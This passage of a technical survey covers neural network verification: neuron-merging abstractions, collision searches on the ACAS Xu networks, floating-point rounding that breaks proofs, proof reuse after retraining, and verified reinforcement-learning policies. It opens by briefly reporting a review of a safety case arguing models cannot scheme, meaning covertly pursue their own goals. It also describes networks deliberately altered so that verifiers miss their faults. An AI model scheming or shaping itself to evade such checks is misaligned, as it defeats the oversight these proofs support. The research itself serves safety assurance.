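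Another option is to compare each version with the one before, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends for systems that change continually. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Comparing versions takes less work than starting again, but small losses can add up. If each update may lower a safety score by one percentage point, ten updates can lower it by ten points without failing any comparison.

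*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers pointed out that some of these abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so the company will be trying to add them, which would undermine the case's assumptions. They asked the company to justify how long the case would stay valid and to state which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

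## Shrinking the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network by merging neurons

Tests cover only the runs that engineers try. For a fairly small neural network, engineers can prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is one of the most popular benchmarks for such proofs.

ACAS Xu compares the position and course of its own aircraft, the ownship, with those of a nearby aircraft, the intruder. Every second it issues one of five advisories: a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which requires no manoeuvre. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes how the designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, computed the advisories in advance,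 and stored them in a lookup table. The table was so large that engineers trained neural networks to imitate it, reducing the size by a factor of 1,000.

ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, one for every combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Six layers of 50 neurons connect these to five outputs. Each output is a score for one advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

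The networks only approximate the table. An engineer can check the table entry by entry, but the networks also respond to all the inputs between the entries, so compressing the table into networks created a need for proofs that cover whole ranges of inputs.

### How merging works

Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a limit on the output, and either finds an input in the range that breaks the limit or proves that there is none. Properties that compare several outputs also fit this form, because engineers can add a few neurons that compute, for example, the difference between two scores. The problem is NP-complete. Each neuron can be on or off, so every extra neuron can double the number of cases.

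Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, shrink the network before passing it to the verifier. They build the smaller network to over-approximate the original, so that its output is at least as high for every input. If the smaller network's output never exceeds a limit, the original's can't either.

The method has three steps:

1. Sort the neurons by their effect on the output. Raising the value of an "increasing" neuron raises the network's output, and raising the value of a "decreasing" neuron lowers it. Many neurons do both, through different connections. Elboher and colleagues replace such a neuron with copies that have the same incoming weights and share out the outgoing ones, so that each copy has a single effect. They also separate positive from negative outgoing weights, which makes up to four copies of each neuron.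 The network's output stays the same.
2. Merge neurons of the same kind within a layer. For increasing neurons, each incoming weight of the merged neuron is the largest of the originals' weights, and for decreasing neurons it is the smallest. The outgoing weights are the sums of the originals' outgoing weights.
3. Run the verifier on the merged network. If it returns a spurious counterexample, refine the network by splitting a merged neuron, and try again.

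A merged neuron takes the largest incoming weights of the increasing neurons it replaces, so its value is at least as high as any of theirs. Its outgoing weights are the sums of theirs, so it has at least their combined effect. This reasoning requires incoming values of 0 or more. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights -1 and 3 and outgoing weights 2 and 1. For an input of -1, the original network outputs 2. The merged neuron has incoming weight 3, receives -3 and outputs 0, so the guarantee fails. Incoming values inside the network can't be negative because they are outputs of other neurons, but sensor inputs such as angles can be. Engineers therefore first have to shift the sensor inputs to start at 0 and adjust the next layer to compensate.

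### A network with two neurons

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons, with incoming weights 1 and 3 and outgoing weights 2 and 1. Its output is 2 × x + 1 × 3x, or 5x. Both are increasing neurons. The merged neuron has the larger of the incoming weights, 3, and the sum of the outgoing weights, also 3, so the merged network's output is 9x.

Suppose the engineers want to prove that the output stays below 10. The merged network never exceeds 9, so the proof succeeds and also holds for the original. If they want to prove that the output stays below 7, the verifier returns a counterexample such as x = 1, where the merged network outputs 9. The original outputs 5, so the counterexample is spurious and the engineers have to split the merged neuron. Splitting it restores the original two neurons, so the work on the merged network was wasted. In a larger network, most neurons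 can stay merged after a split.

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) uses a different merging rule, which gives the merged network a range for each weight and so produces a range of possible outputs. The paper shows that simply taking the range of the original weights is unsound. If two neurons have weights of 1 throughout, the network outputs 2 for an input of 1, but a single merged neuron with weights of 1 outputs only 1. The outgoing range must also be multiplied by the number of merged neurons. In the earlier example, the corrected rule gives an output between 2x and 12x, which contains the true value, 5x. Unlike the 2019 method, it also provides a lower bound, but its upper bound is too loose to prove even that the output stays below 10.

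### Results on the ACAS Xu networks

Elboher and colleagues tested their method with Marabou, an existing verifier, and gave each query up to 20 hours. They ran 90 queries to check two properties on each of the 45 networks, and another 900 to check robustness, meaning that a small change in the inputs should not change the advisory.

| | Marabou alone | Marabou with merging |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, of 90 property queries | 35 | 58 |
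| Median time on those both solved | 63,671 seconds | 1,045 seconds |
| Solved, of 900 robustness queries | 893 | 805 |
| Median time on those both solved | 15.07 seconds | 0.026 seconds |

Merging was much faster than Marabou alone on typical queries of both types, but it failed on 88 more robustness queries. A likely reason is that each spurious counterexample forces the verifier to start again on a larger network. Merging also didn't always make the network smaller. The copying step turns 300 hidden neurons into as many as 1,200, and merging as far as possible then leaves at most four per layer, or 24 in total, but refinement adds neurons back. On the 90 property queries, the networks on which the verifier reached an answer had 385 neurons on average, against 310 in the original (counting inputs and outputs). They were still easier to verify, probably because many of the original neurons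 remained merged.

Three papers from 2022 improved on this method. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, sort neurons only into increasing and decreasing ones, so the copying step at most doubles the network. They also remove neurons by freezing them, which means replacing an increasing neuron with a constant equal to its highest possible value, and a decreasing neuron with its lowest. In the two-neuron example, the neuron with incoming weight 1 never exceeds 1. Freezing it at 1 gives an output of 3x + 2, which stays between 5x and 5 in this range.

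| Version of the example | Output | Highest output | "Below 10" | "Below 7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5x | 5 | true | true |
| Merged | 9x | 9 | proved | spurious counterexample |
| Merged, with weight ranges | 2x to 12x | 12 | spurious counterexample | spurious counterexample |
| One neuron frozen | 3x + 2 | 5 | proved | proved |

Liu and colleagues ran 900 robustness queries on the ACAS Xu networks at each of four sizes of input change, with a limit of one hour per query. For the largest change, their tool solved 886 queries, while the 2019 method solved 327 or 233, depending on how far it merged neurons at the start. The 2019 method's final networks averaged between 684 and 887 hidden neurons, more than the original 300, while Liu and colleagues' averaged between 210 and 271.

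Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, adjust the limit as well as the network. If the merged network's output is always at least some amount higher than the original's, engineers can raise the limit by that amount. If x lies between 0.9 and 1 in the example, the merged network outputs at least 8.1 and the original at most 5, a gap of at least 3.1. The original therefore stays below 7 if the merged network stays below 10.1, which it does. In this small example, the bound of 5 already proves that the original stays below 7, so raising the limit saves work only when the gap is easier to estimate than the original's highest output.

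*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) describes a way to reuse earlier verification results after a merged neuron is split. If the verifier has found that no violation occurs while the merged neuron is on, then under certain conditions none can occur while both of its parts are on, and the verifier can skip those cases. On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, this reduced timeouts from 125 to 102. The bookkeeping took nearly 10% of the running time.

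### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The fastest verifiers now keep all the neurons but over-approximate each one's output. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z lies between -1 and 3. Its output is then at least 0 and at most 0.75 × (z + 1), a straight line that rises from 0 to 3. Straight-line bounds are easy to pass from layer to layer, and graphics processors can compute huge numbers of them at once. If the final bound is too loose, the verifier splits a neuron into two cases, on and off, in each of which its output is exactly a straight line. This is also refinement, but it splits cases instead of changing the network's structure.

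*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, were among the smaller ones. The contest had 186 queries about them, with a limit of 116 seconds each. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, the queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

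The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some queries about that classifier change a single pixel, and others change the whole image. On six image classifiers trained specifically to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 queries undecided after 1,000 seconds each. The contest's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed that benchmark, kept them small because such networks are hard to verify. In the one text benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifiers check a network of about 4,000 parameters that classifies those numbers, so the proofs don't cover the language model.

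A verifier's proof is also reliable only if the verifier works correctly. Counting missing counterexamples, the contest's winner had 1 incorrect result, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and an early prototype that came last had 955. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 queries with no incorrect results, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Rounding errors are part of the difficulty. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to supply a proof with each "proved" verdict, so that a separate program could check it.

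### From one advisory to a whole encounter

All these proofs concern a single run of a network. A typical ACAS Xu property is that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network advises a turn. But an encounter can last several minutes, with a new advisory every second. Each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the inputs to the next run and can change which of the 45 networks computes the next advisory. Whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole closed loop of networks, aircraft and their motion.

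The delivery robot shows why the difference matters. Suppose engineers prove that its planner never chooses a route that uses more than 2 units of charge. That proof holds whether the battery starts at 9 or at 8, but a robot that starts at 8 and uses 2 units every time runs out of charge.

Bak and Tran set out to prove that ACAS Xu is safe as a closed loop. They favoured the system by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A collision means the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when no vertical separation remains. Encounters begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, which is outside the system's range.

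They grouped the aircraft states into cells and searched backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all possible collisions into cells 500 feet wide, with speeds grouped in steps of 100 feet per second and headings in steps of 1.5 degrees. Together with the previous advisory and the two possible kinds of vertical motion (level or converging), this made 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory that the ownship was following.
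3. They divided those earlier states into cells and ran the networks once per cell, on rounded values. They kept only the cells in which a network really issues that advisory.
4. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier states were left, the collision was unreachable. If the search arrived at a state outside the system's range, they had found an encounter that ends in a collision.

This method only requires running the networks, so their size and internal structure hardly matter. The networks must have few inputs, though, because the number of cells grows rapidly with each added input. A collision found this way might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each encounter with the original networks and unrounded inputs. If the aircraft missed each other in the replay, the two researchers halved the cell sizes and searched again.

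The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying the encounters with the original networks also produced collisions. Bak and Tran describe four of these encounters in detail. Speeds are in feet per second (1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h).

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear |
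| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship is already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into the path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The system keeps advising right turns until the aircraft pass 498.5 feet apart |
| 111 | 390 | The advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn 16 seconds before the collision |

The 114 feet per second case is the most worrying, because the aircraft would not have collided without the system. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions. In the 140 feet per second case, the network advised a turn at the earliest opportunity and the aircraft still collided, which shows how little a proof about single advisories can guarantee.

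Simulation would probably have missed several of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, and an average of about 17 encounters per batch ended in a collision. Across all 150 million encounters, no collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. For aircraft that started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch.

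The search also produced a proof for a narrower range of conditions, with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Using smaller cells, it checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no collisions. The proof applies to a system that rounds its inputs before running the networks, but not to the original system, where an aircraft near the edge of a cell may receive a different advisory from the one for the cell's rounded values. Bak and Tran suggest building the rounding into the real system so that it matches the abstraction. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

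### Whether the original tables fail too

Bak and Tran tested only the networks, which came from an early prototype, and not the original lookup tables. It therefore remains open whether the tables fail in the same places. Testing the tables would show whether compression caused the collisions or preserved faults in the design.

When the ownship flies at 140 feet per second, the collision seems to happen because the system doesn't react until the intruder is 60,760 feet away. If the tables have the same limit, they probably fail there too. The sudden switch from left to right looks more like an effect of compression. It happens as the angle to the intruder passes from -180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump causes the collision. A table could avoid the problem by storing matching entries at both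 ends. Engineers with access to the tables could check whether they also fail by replaying the four encounters with them, or by running the whole backward search on them, since it only needs a controller that it can run on each cell.

### Abstracting the loop as well as the network

Neuron merging could still help prove properties of the closed loop, as one part of a larger abstraction. Engineers would divide the aircraft states into cells. For each cell, they would list every advisory the networks might issue there and every cell the aircraft might reach one second later under each of those advisories. The resulting abstract model includes every step of the real loop, so a proof that the model never reaches a collision also applies to the real loop.

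Merged networks could supply the list of advisories. For example, the system issues the advisory with the lowest score, so proving that a strong right turn always scores higher than a weak one in some cell rules out the strong turn there. Such a proof bounds the difference between two outputs, which is the kind of property that merging preserves. Without the list of reachable cells, however, even a complete set of these proofs for all 45 networks would not show that the aircraft stay apart.

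In 2019 Julian and Kochenderfer built a closed-loop abstraction of this kind for Horizontal CAS, a simpler system with smaller networks. According to Bak and Tran, it could allow for sensor errors, imprecise turns and delays in the pilot's response. But it covered only one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder, and took 227 hours of processor time, mostly to analyse the networks over 74 million cells. Bak and Tran's method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same two speeds in 61 seconds, but the proof relied on more favourable assumptions and held only with the inputs rounded.

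## Proofs about a network that is later rounded, compressed or retrained

Most of the ACAS Xu proofs ignore the rounding that happens when a computer runs the network. Developers may also round the weights, remove some of them or train the network further after the proof. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) describes one set of weights as having several interpretations, such as a function over real numbers, a function in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and a function in k-bit fixed-point arithmetic. A proof about one of these functions covers another only if engineers can show how the two are related.

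### Why the computed output can leave the proved range

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds the result of every operation to fit. For example, a computer that keeps three significant decimal digits and adds 1000, 1 and -1000 from left to right gets 1001, rounds it to 1000, subtracts 1000 and ends with 0. If it adds 1000 and -1000 first, it gets the correct sum, 1.

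A proof over real numbers that this sum is at least 0.5 is correct, but the computer can still output 0. The same happens in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks, with 16,777,216 in place of 1000.

The order of addition often varies because graphics processors split long sums among many units. It can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes together. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations that other people have run, notes that some systems remove this variation, but that doing so makes them considerably slower and takes a lot of engineering work.

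Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, for example by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up in interval arithmetic. On the three-digit computer, the next number above 1000 is 1010. If the verifier adds from left to right, it gets the interval 1000 to 1010, then 0 to 10 after subtracting 1000. If it adds the large numbers first, it gets an interval containing only 1. Both intervals contain the true sum, but the second excludes the 0 that the computer may produce.

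*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, proves that if the computer may add in any order, then for any standard floating-point format there are inputs for which some order gives the verifier an interval that misses a possible output. The proof covers interval arithmetic and two more precise families of methods. The lower bound is safe if the verifier adds in the order that produces the smallest computed result. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give that order, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

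They also tested eight well-known verifiers on four altered versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. They had altered the network so that it would be about 98% accurate in some computing environments and almost always wrong in others. All eight verifiers detected the easiest version, and each missed at least two of the others. In the hardest version, the bad behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should still detect it, because nobody can reliably list all the orders that a complex system might use.

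Szász and colleagues conclude that proofs should be about the deployed network and will need strong assumptions about where it runs. If the computer always performs the same operations in the same known order, a verifier that follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules gives a sound bound. They offer no method for computers that vary the order of operations.

### How often rounding breaks a proof

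Szász and colleagues built their networks to mislead verifiers, so their results don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had earlier found inputs on which the guarantees of two verifiers fail. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) looked for such failures in three image classifiers. An existing program had certified the classifiers as robust to changes up to a given size at many inputs. That program calculates exactly and has been formally verified, so any failure had to come from rounding in the network.

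Murray found failures in all three classifiers, but only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size, far smaller than the standard test sizes of 0.141 to 0.3. At the standard sizes, the search found no failure for any certified test image until Murray altered the weights to amplify rounding errors. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the search found false certificates for 24, 204 and 370 test images in the three classifiers. The certifying program could not distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones because it does not account for rounding in the network. For an ordinary 32-bit network from a trusted developer, the risk is probably small, but the proof is not evidence of that.

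Rounding can also remove a violation. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated networks from the annual verification contest into C code and replayed the known counterexamples for 208 false properties. For two of these properties, none of the counterexamples still produced a violation.

### Proofs that cover the executed network

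One solution is to calculate how far rounding can move the output and include that amount in the proof. Murray starts from a standard robustness test. Suppose the winning class leads its nearest rival by 0.5 and the lead can change by at most 3 for each unit of change in the input. An input change of 0.1 then reduces the lead by at most 0.3, so the answer stays the same. The proof still works if rounding can reduce the lead by a further 0.15, for a total of 0.45, but fails if rounding can reduce it by a further 0.25, for a total of 0.55. With the extra term, the real-valued model over-approximates the network that the computer runs.

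The loss depends on the task. The table gives the percentage of test images that the 32-bit network classifies correctly and the method proves robust. The last column also uses measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network.

| Images | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Clothing | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
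| Small colour photographs | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

Each proof takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Murray also tested ERAN, an older verifier that allows for rounding, after adjusting it in ERAN's favour. On the colour photographs, ERAN's score fell from 41.26% to 3.00% once it included 32-bit rounding. Allowing for rounding doesn't lower either tool's score with 64-bit numbers, but neither tool can prove anything with 16-bit numbers. That limitation matters because specialised chips increasingly use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats. Murray's proofs also assume that the computer rounds every operation in the standard way, which some chips don't do.

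Another approach is to verify the program code, bit by bit, with tools designed for ordinary software. This can catch errors that don't appear in real-number arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function that divides x by |x| + 1 and should never decrease as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. They tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, none with more than 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% and the wrong one on 3%. They usually couldn't handle more than one layer at a time.

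Fixed-point arithmetic stores numbers as scaled integers, so addition is exact and its order doesn't matter unless a result is too large to store. Rounding still happens after multiplications, but the error has a known limit. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that verifying fixed-point networks remains in NP for the usual properties, which compare weighted sums of inputs or outputs with limits. The theoretical worst case is therefore no harder than for real-valued networks. Properties about individual bits are harder to verify. The result describes how difficulty grows with size and doesn't provide a fast verification tool.

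### When an old proof covers new weights

Rounding during computation leaves a network's weights unchanged, but developers also change the weights themselves. Quantisation stores them in a shorter format such as 8-bit integers, pruning sets the least important ones to zero, and fine-tuning continues training for a short time. A proof about the old weights doesn't automatically apply to the new ones, but many of its steps may still be valid.

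Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, explain how to reuse it. A typical proof gives a range for the values in each layer. The ranges still work for the new network if three conditions hold:

- the new first layer sends every allowed input into the old range for that layer;
- each later layer sends everything in the previous layer's old range into its own old range;
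- the last layer sends everything in the range before it to a safe output.

The earlier two-neuron network has an input between 0 and 1, incoming weights 1 and 3, and outgoing weights 2 and 1. The engineers want its output to stay below 7. Suppose their proof recorded slightly loose upper bounds of 1.2 for the first neuron and 3.3 for the second. The output is then at most 2 × 1.2 + 3.3, or 5.7.

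Fine-tuning changes the incoming weights to 1.1 and 3.2 and the first outgoing weight to 2.1. The neurons now reach at most 1.1 and 3.2, within the old ranges. The new bound on the output is 2.1 × 1.2 + 3.3, or 5.82, so the property still holds. Each layer needs only a small check, and the checks can run in parallel.

If fine-tuning had raised the first incoming weight to 1.5, the first neuron would have left its old range. Cheng and Yan suggest widening such a range and recomputing the ranges of later layers until one fits inside its old range again. Here the first neuron's limit becomes 1.5 and the output is at most 6.45, so the repair succeeds. In the worst case, the first layer leaves its old range, no later layer returns to its own, and the engineers have to start the proof again. Slack in the ranges helps because almost any increase in the weights would break a range that had none.

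A more precise calculation is sometimes enough to reuse an old proof. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, two inputs that used to range from -1 to 1 can now reach 1.1. The old proof limited one neuron to 12, and a rough recalculation raises that limit to 12.4. An exact calculation over the first two layers shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the old proof still applies. Cheng and Yan also show that a smaller network made by merging neurons can be reused if it over-approximates the retrained network too.

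This was tested on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a lane using a camera. While the car drove, a monitor recorded when neuron values went outside the range used in the proof. The engineers then widened the range and verified again, which took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original verification time. After fine-tuning, the checks took between 4% and 38% of the original time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. The proofs covered only the layers after the image-processing part of the network, because verifiers at the time couldn't handle the rest.

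Engineers can also compare the old and new networks directly, which researchers call differential verification. If the old output never exceeds 5 and the new output always stays within 0.8 of it, the new output never exceeds 5.8. Murray points out that these methods usually assume both networks run in real arithmetic, so engineers still have to allow for rounding.

### Saving time on the next proof

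Some methods use the old proof only to speed up the new one. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, store "templates", which are regions of values at a middle layer that always lead to the right answer. For a changed network, their program adjusts each template and checks once that it still leads to the right answer. It can then stop verifying a query as soon as the query's values at that layer fall inside a template. Otherwise, it completes the proof in the usual way.

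The method saves time when many queries concern the same image. For example, there are 729 ways to place a 2-by-2 patch on a handwritten digit, and one template can cover many of them. For quantised networks, the method was up to 4.1 times as fast as verifying from scratch, with a median of 1.55. It doesn't save time on the common query where every pixel may change slightly, because each template then covers too few queries.

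*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses the list of cases from the old proof, where each case sets particular neurons to on or off. The cases cover every possibility for any network with the same layout, whatever its weights. The verifier can therefore start with the cases that worked last time, leave out splits that helped little, and recalculate the bounds with the new weights. In a small example, this takes three bound calculations, compared with nine when verifying from scratch.

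Verification with reuse was on average 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu networks. The largest gains were on hard queries, one of which took 75.5 seconds from scratch and 1.7 seconds with reuse. Easy queries sometimes became slightly slower.

Ugare and colleagues also calculate how much the last layer's weights can change before the old list of cases might no longer be enough. The limit is the smallest slack in any case of the old proof, divided by the maximum length of the vector entering that layer and by a factor that depends on the property. For example, if the smallest slack is 2, the maximum length is 10 and the factor is 1, the weights can change by 0.2, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. They have no such formula for changes across all layers.

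In the experiments, both methods stopped saving time when the networks became too different. The table gives each method's speed relative to verification from scratch, so a figure below 1 means reuse was slower.

| Method and network | Reuse saves time | Reuse saves little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Templates, digits, fully connected network | 60% of weights pruned: 2.78 | 70% pruned: 1.09 |
| Templates, digits, convolutional network | 80% pruned: 1.36 | 90% pruned: 0.97 |
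| Templates, colour photographs, three random pixels changed | 16-bit weights: 1.75 | 8-bit weights: 1.00 |
| Old cases, five image classifiers | Every weight changed by 2%: 1.29 to 1.97 | Every weight changed by 10%: 0.57 to 1.05 |

The percentage of pruned weights is a poor guide to whether reusing a proof will help, because the two digit networks stopped benefiting at different percentages. Ugare and colleagues suggest running both versions of a network on some sample images and measuring how much the values in each layer differ. The fully connected network still benefited when the largest relative difference was 10% but not when it was 16%, and the convolutional network still benefited at 27% but not at 47%. The measurement takes very little time, so engineers can make it before deciding whether to reuse a proof. A poor match wastes time but can't lead to a false proof, because both programs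 still check the new network before they report a proof.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that using templates without checking whether they would help could slow verification, even when the network stayed the same. Their program chooses where to place templates and skips them when they are unlikely to help, which made it 1.3 times as fast on average as an earlier template method. In one test with 750,000 queries, they raised the share of queries that fell inside a template from 58% to 85%, but verification only went from 1.28 to 1.41 times as fast as it was without templates.

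*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses combinations of on and off neurons that the verifier has already found impossible. These combinations remain impossible in later, narrower queries about the same network, and skipping them made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. Retraining could make one of them possible, so a verifier can't simply reuse them with new weights, as it can reuse a list of cases.

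A transferred proof covers only one way of running the new network. In the 2022 experiments, the computer converted the 8-bit weights back to floating-point numbers before calculating. A chip that does the whole calculation with 8-bit integers computes a different function, which needs a separate argument. Both methods by Ugare and colleagues also require the old and new networks to have the same layout. Pruning keeps the layout if it only sets weights to zero, but a smaller network trained to imitate the original needs a new proof.

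## Reinforcement-learning policies trained and checked on grouped states

The methods for rounded and retrained networks start with a given network and look for a proof that fits it. Engineers can instead choose the abstraction first and then train a network to fit it. Researchers have tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The result is a policy, usually a neural network that maps the current state to an action. The state of a car or a pendulum is a list of continuous measurements, so the policy faces infinitely many states and may switch actions between any two of them.

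Bak and Tran's proof for ACAS Xu held only if the system rounded its inputs before running the networks. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds the rounding into the training.

### Training on cells

Jin and colleagues divide the range of each measurement into equal intervals. A cell consists of one interval for each measurement. During training, the program finds the cell that contains the current state and passes only the cell's limits to the network. One of their tasks is Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. With large cells, a car at position 0.19 with velocity 0.01 is in the cell with positions 0 to 0.2 and velocities 0 to 0.02, and the network receives 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02. It receives the same numbers for every state in the cell, so it chooses the same action throughout.

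After training, the researchers build a transition system out of the cells:

1. Start with every cell that contains a possible starting state.
2. Run the network once on the cell to get its action.
3. Use the equations of motion to calculate the lowest and highest value that each measurement can reach if the system takes this action from anywhere in the cell. These limits form a box.
4. To allow for disturbances, widen the box by a fixed margin.
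5. Add a step from the cell to every cell that the box overlaps, and repeat the process for the new cells.

In the Mountain Car example, the box covers positions 0.11 to 0.39 and velocities 0.015 to 0.025. It overlaps four cells, so the model includes a step to each of them. The box fills less than a fifth of the four cells' combined area, but the model allows the car to be anywhere in them.

By the soundness theorem, if the system moves from state s to state t, the model has a step from the cell of s to the cell of t. This is the step part of the homomorphism condition. The box contains t because its limits account for every state in the cell of s, and the listed cells cover the box. The proof relies on the policy taking a single action throughout the cell, which also means engineers need to run the network only once per cell, as in Bak and Tran's search. The researchers then pass the transition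 system to an existing model checker.

### The cost in cells and reward

Jin and colleagues tested the method on four control tasks and stopped each search at 10 million cells. The table shows the runs without disturbances.

| Task | Property | Cells searched | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | The angle stays within 90 degrees | 1,100 | 2 seconds | Proved |
| Pendulum | After a negative angle, the angular velocity eventually reaches 0 or more | 1,100 | 2 seconds | Violation in the model |
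| Mountain Car | The car reaches its destination | 1.3 million | 19 minutes | Proved |
| Cartpole | A cart keeps a pole nearly upright without moving too far | 10 million | 4.1 hours | Undecided |
| Platoon | Four cars in a line never collide | 10 million | 6.0 hours | Undecided |

The researchers attribute the pendulum's violation to the extra steps in the model. They describe the last two properties as partially verified. The search works outwards from the starting cells, so if it stops early it covers only the first part of each run and could miss a later violation. The starting regions were also small. The Mountain Car proof covers only a car starting at rest on a strip of track 0.0001 wide, a full unit from the destination.

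Policies trained on cells eventually earned about as much reward as ordinary policies, although two of them lagged during training. Mountain Car needed cells only 0.00001 wide in position and 0.000001 in velocity to do this. The pendulum did equally well with cells of 0.01, but Cartpole's reward fell noticeably with coarse cells. Cartpole has four measurements, so making cells ten times finer in each one multiplies the number needed to fill a region by 10,000.

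The researchers tried Cartpole again with four cell sizes, requiring the pole to stay within about 12 degrees of upright. The three coarser sizes produced violations in the model, and the search on the finest reached its limit, this time a million cells. When they relaxed the requirement to about 12.6 degrees, the two intermediate sizes gave complete proofs, in 13 and 8 minutes. It remains unknown whether those two controllers keep the pole within 12 degrees.

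Refinement also takes more work here than in the procedure of Clarke and colleagues, where the system stays fixed while the abstraction improves. Training on finer cells produces a different policy, so an earlier counterexample may disappear because it was spurious or because the new policy behaves differently.

Later work uses the same idea to calculate which states a system can reach. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) describes a sound method that treats the trained network as a black box and so avoids over-approximating it. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) instead uses verification results to guide training. Its method needed fewer training steps than Trainify, an abstraction-based tool, on most tasks, though according to the paper, black-box verification should be faster.

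### Grouping the states of a finished policy

Engineers can train a policy on cells only if they control the training. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) verifies policies that already exist. These policies choose actions at random, using probabilities that the network sets for each state. For example, a policy might brake with probability 0.7 and accelerate with probability 0.3.

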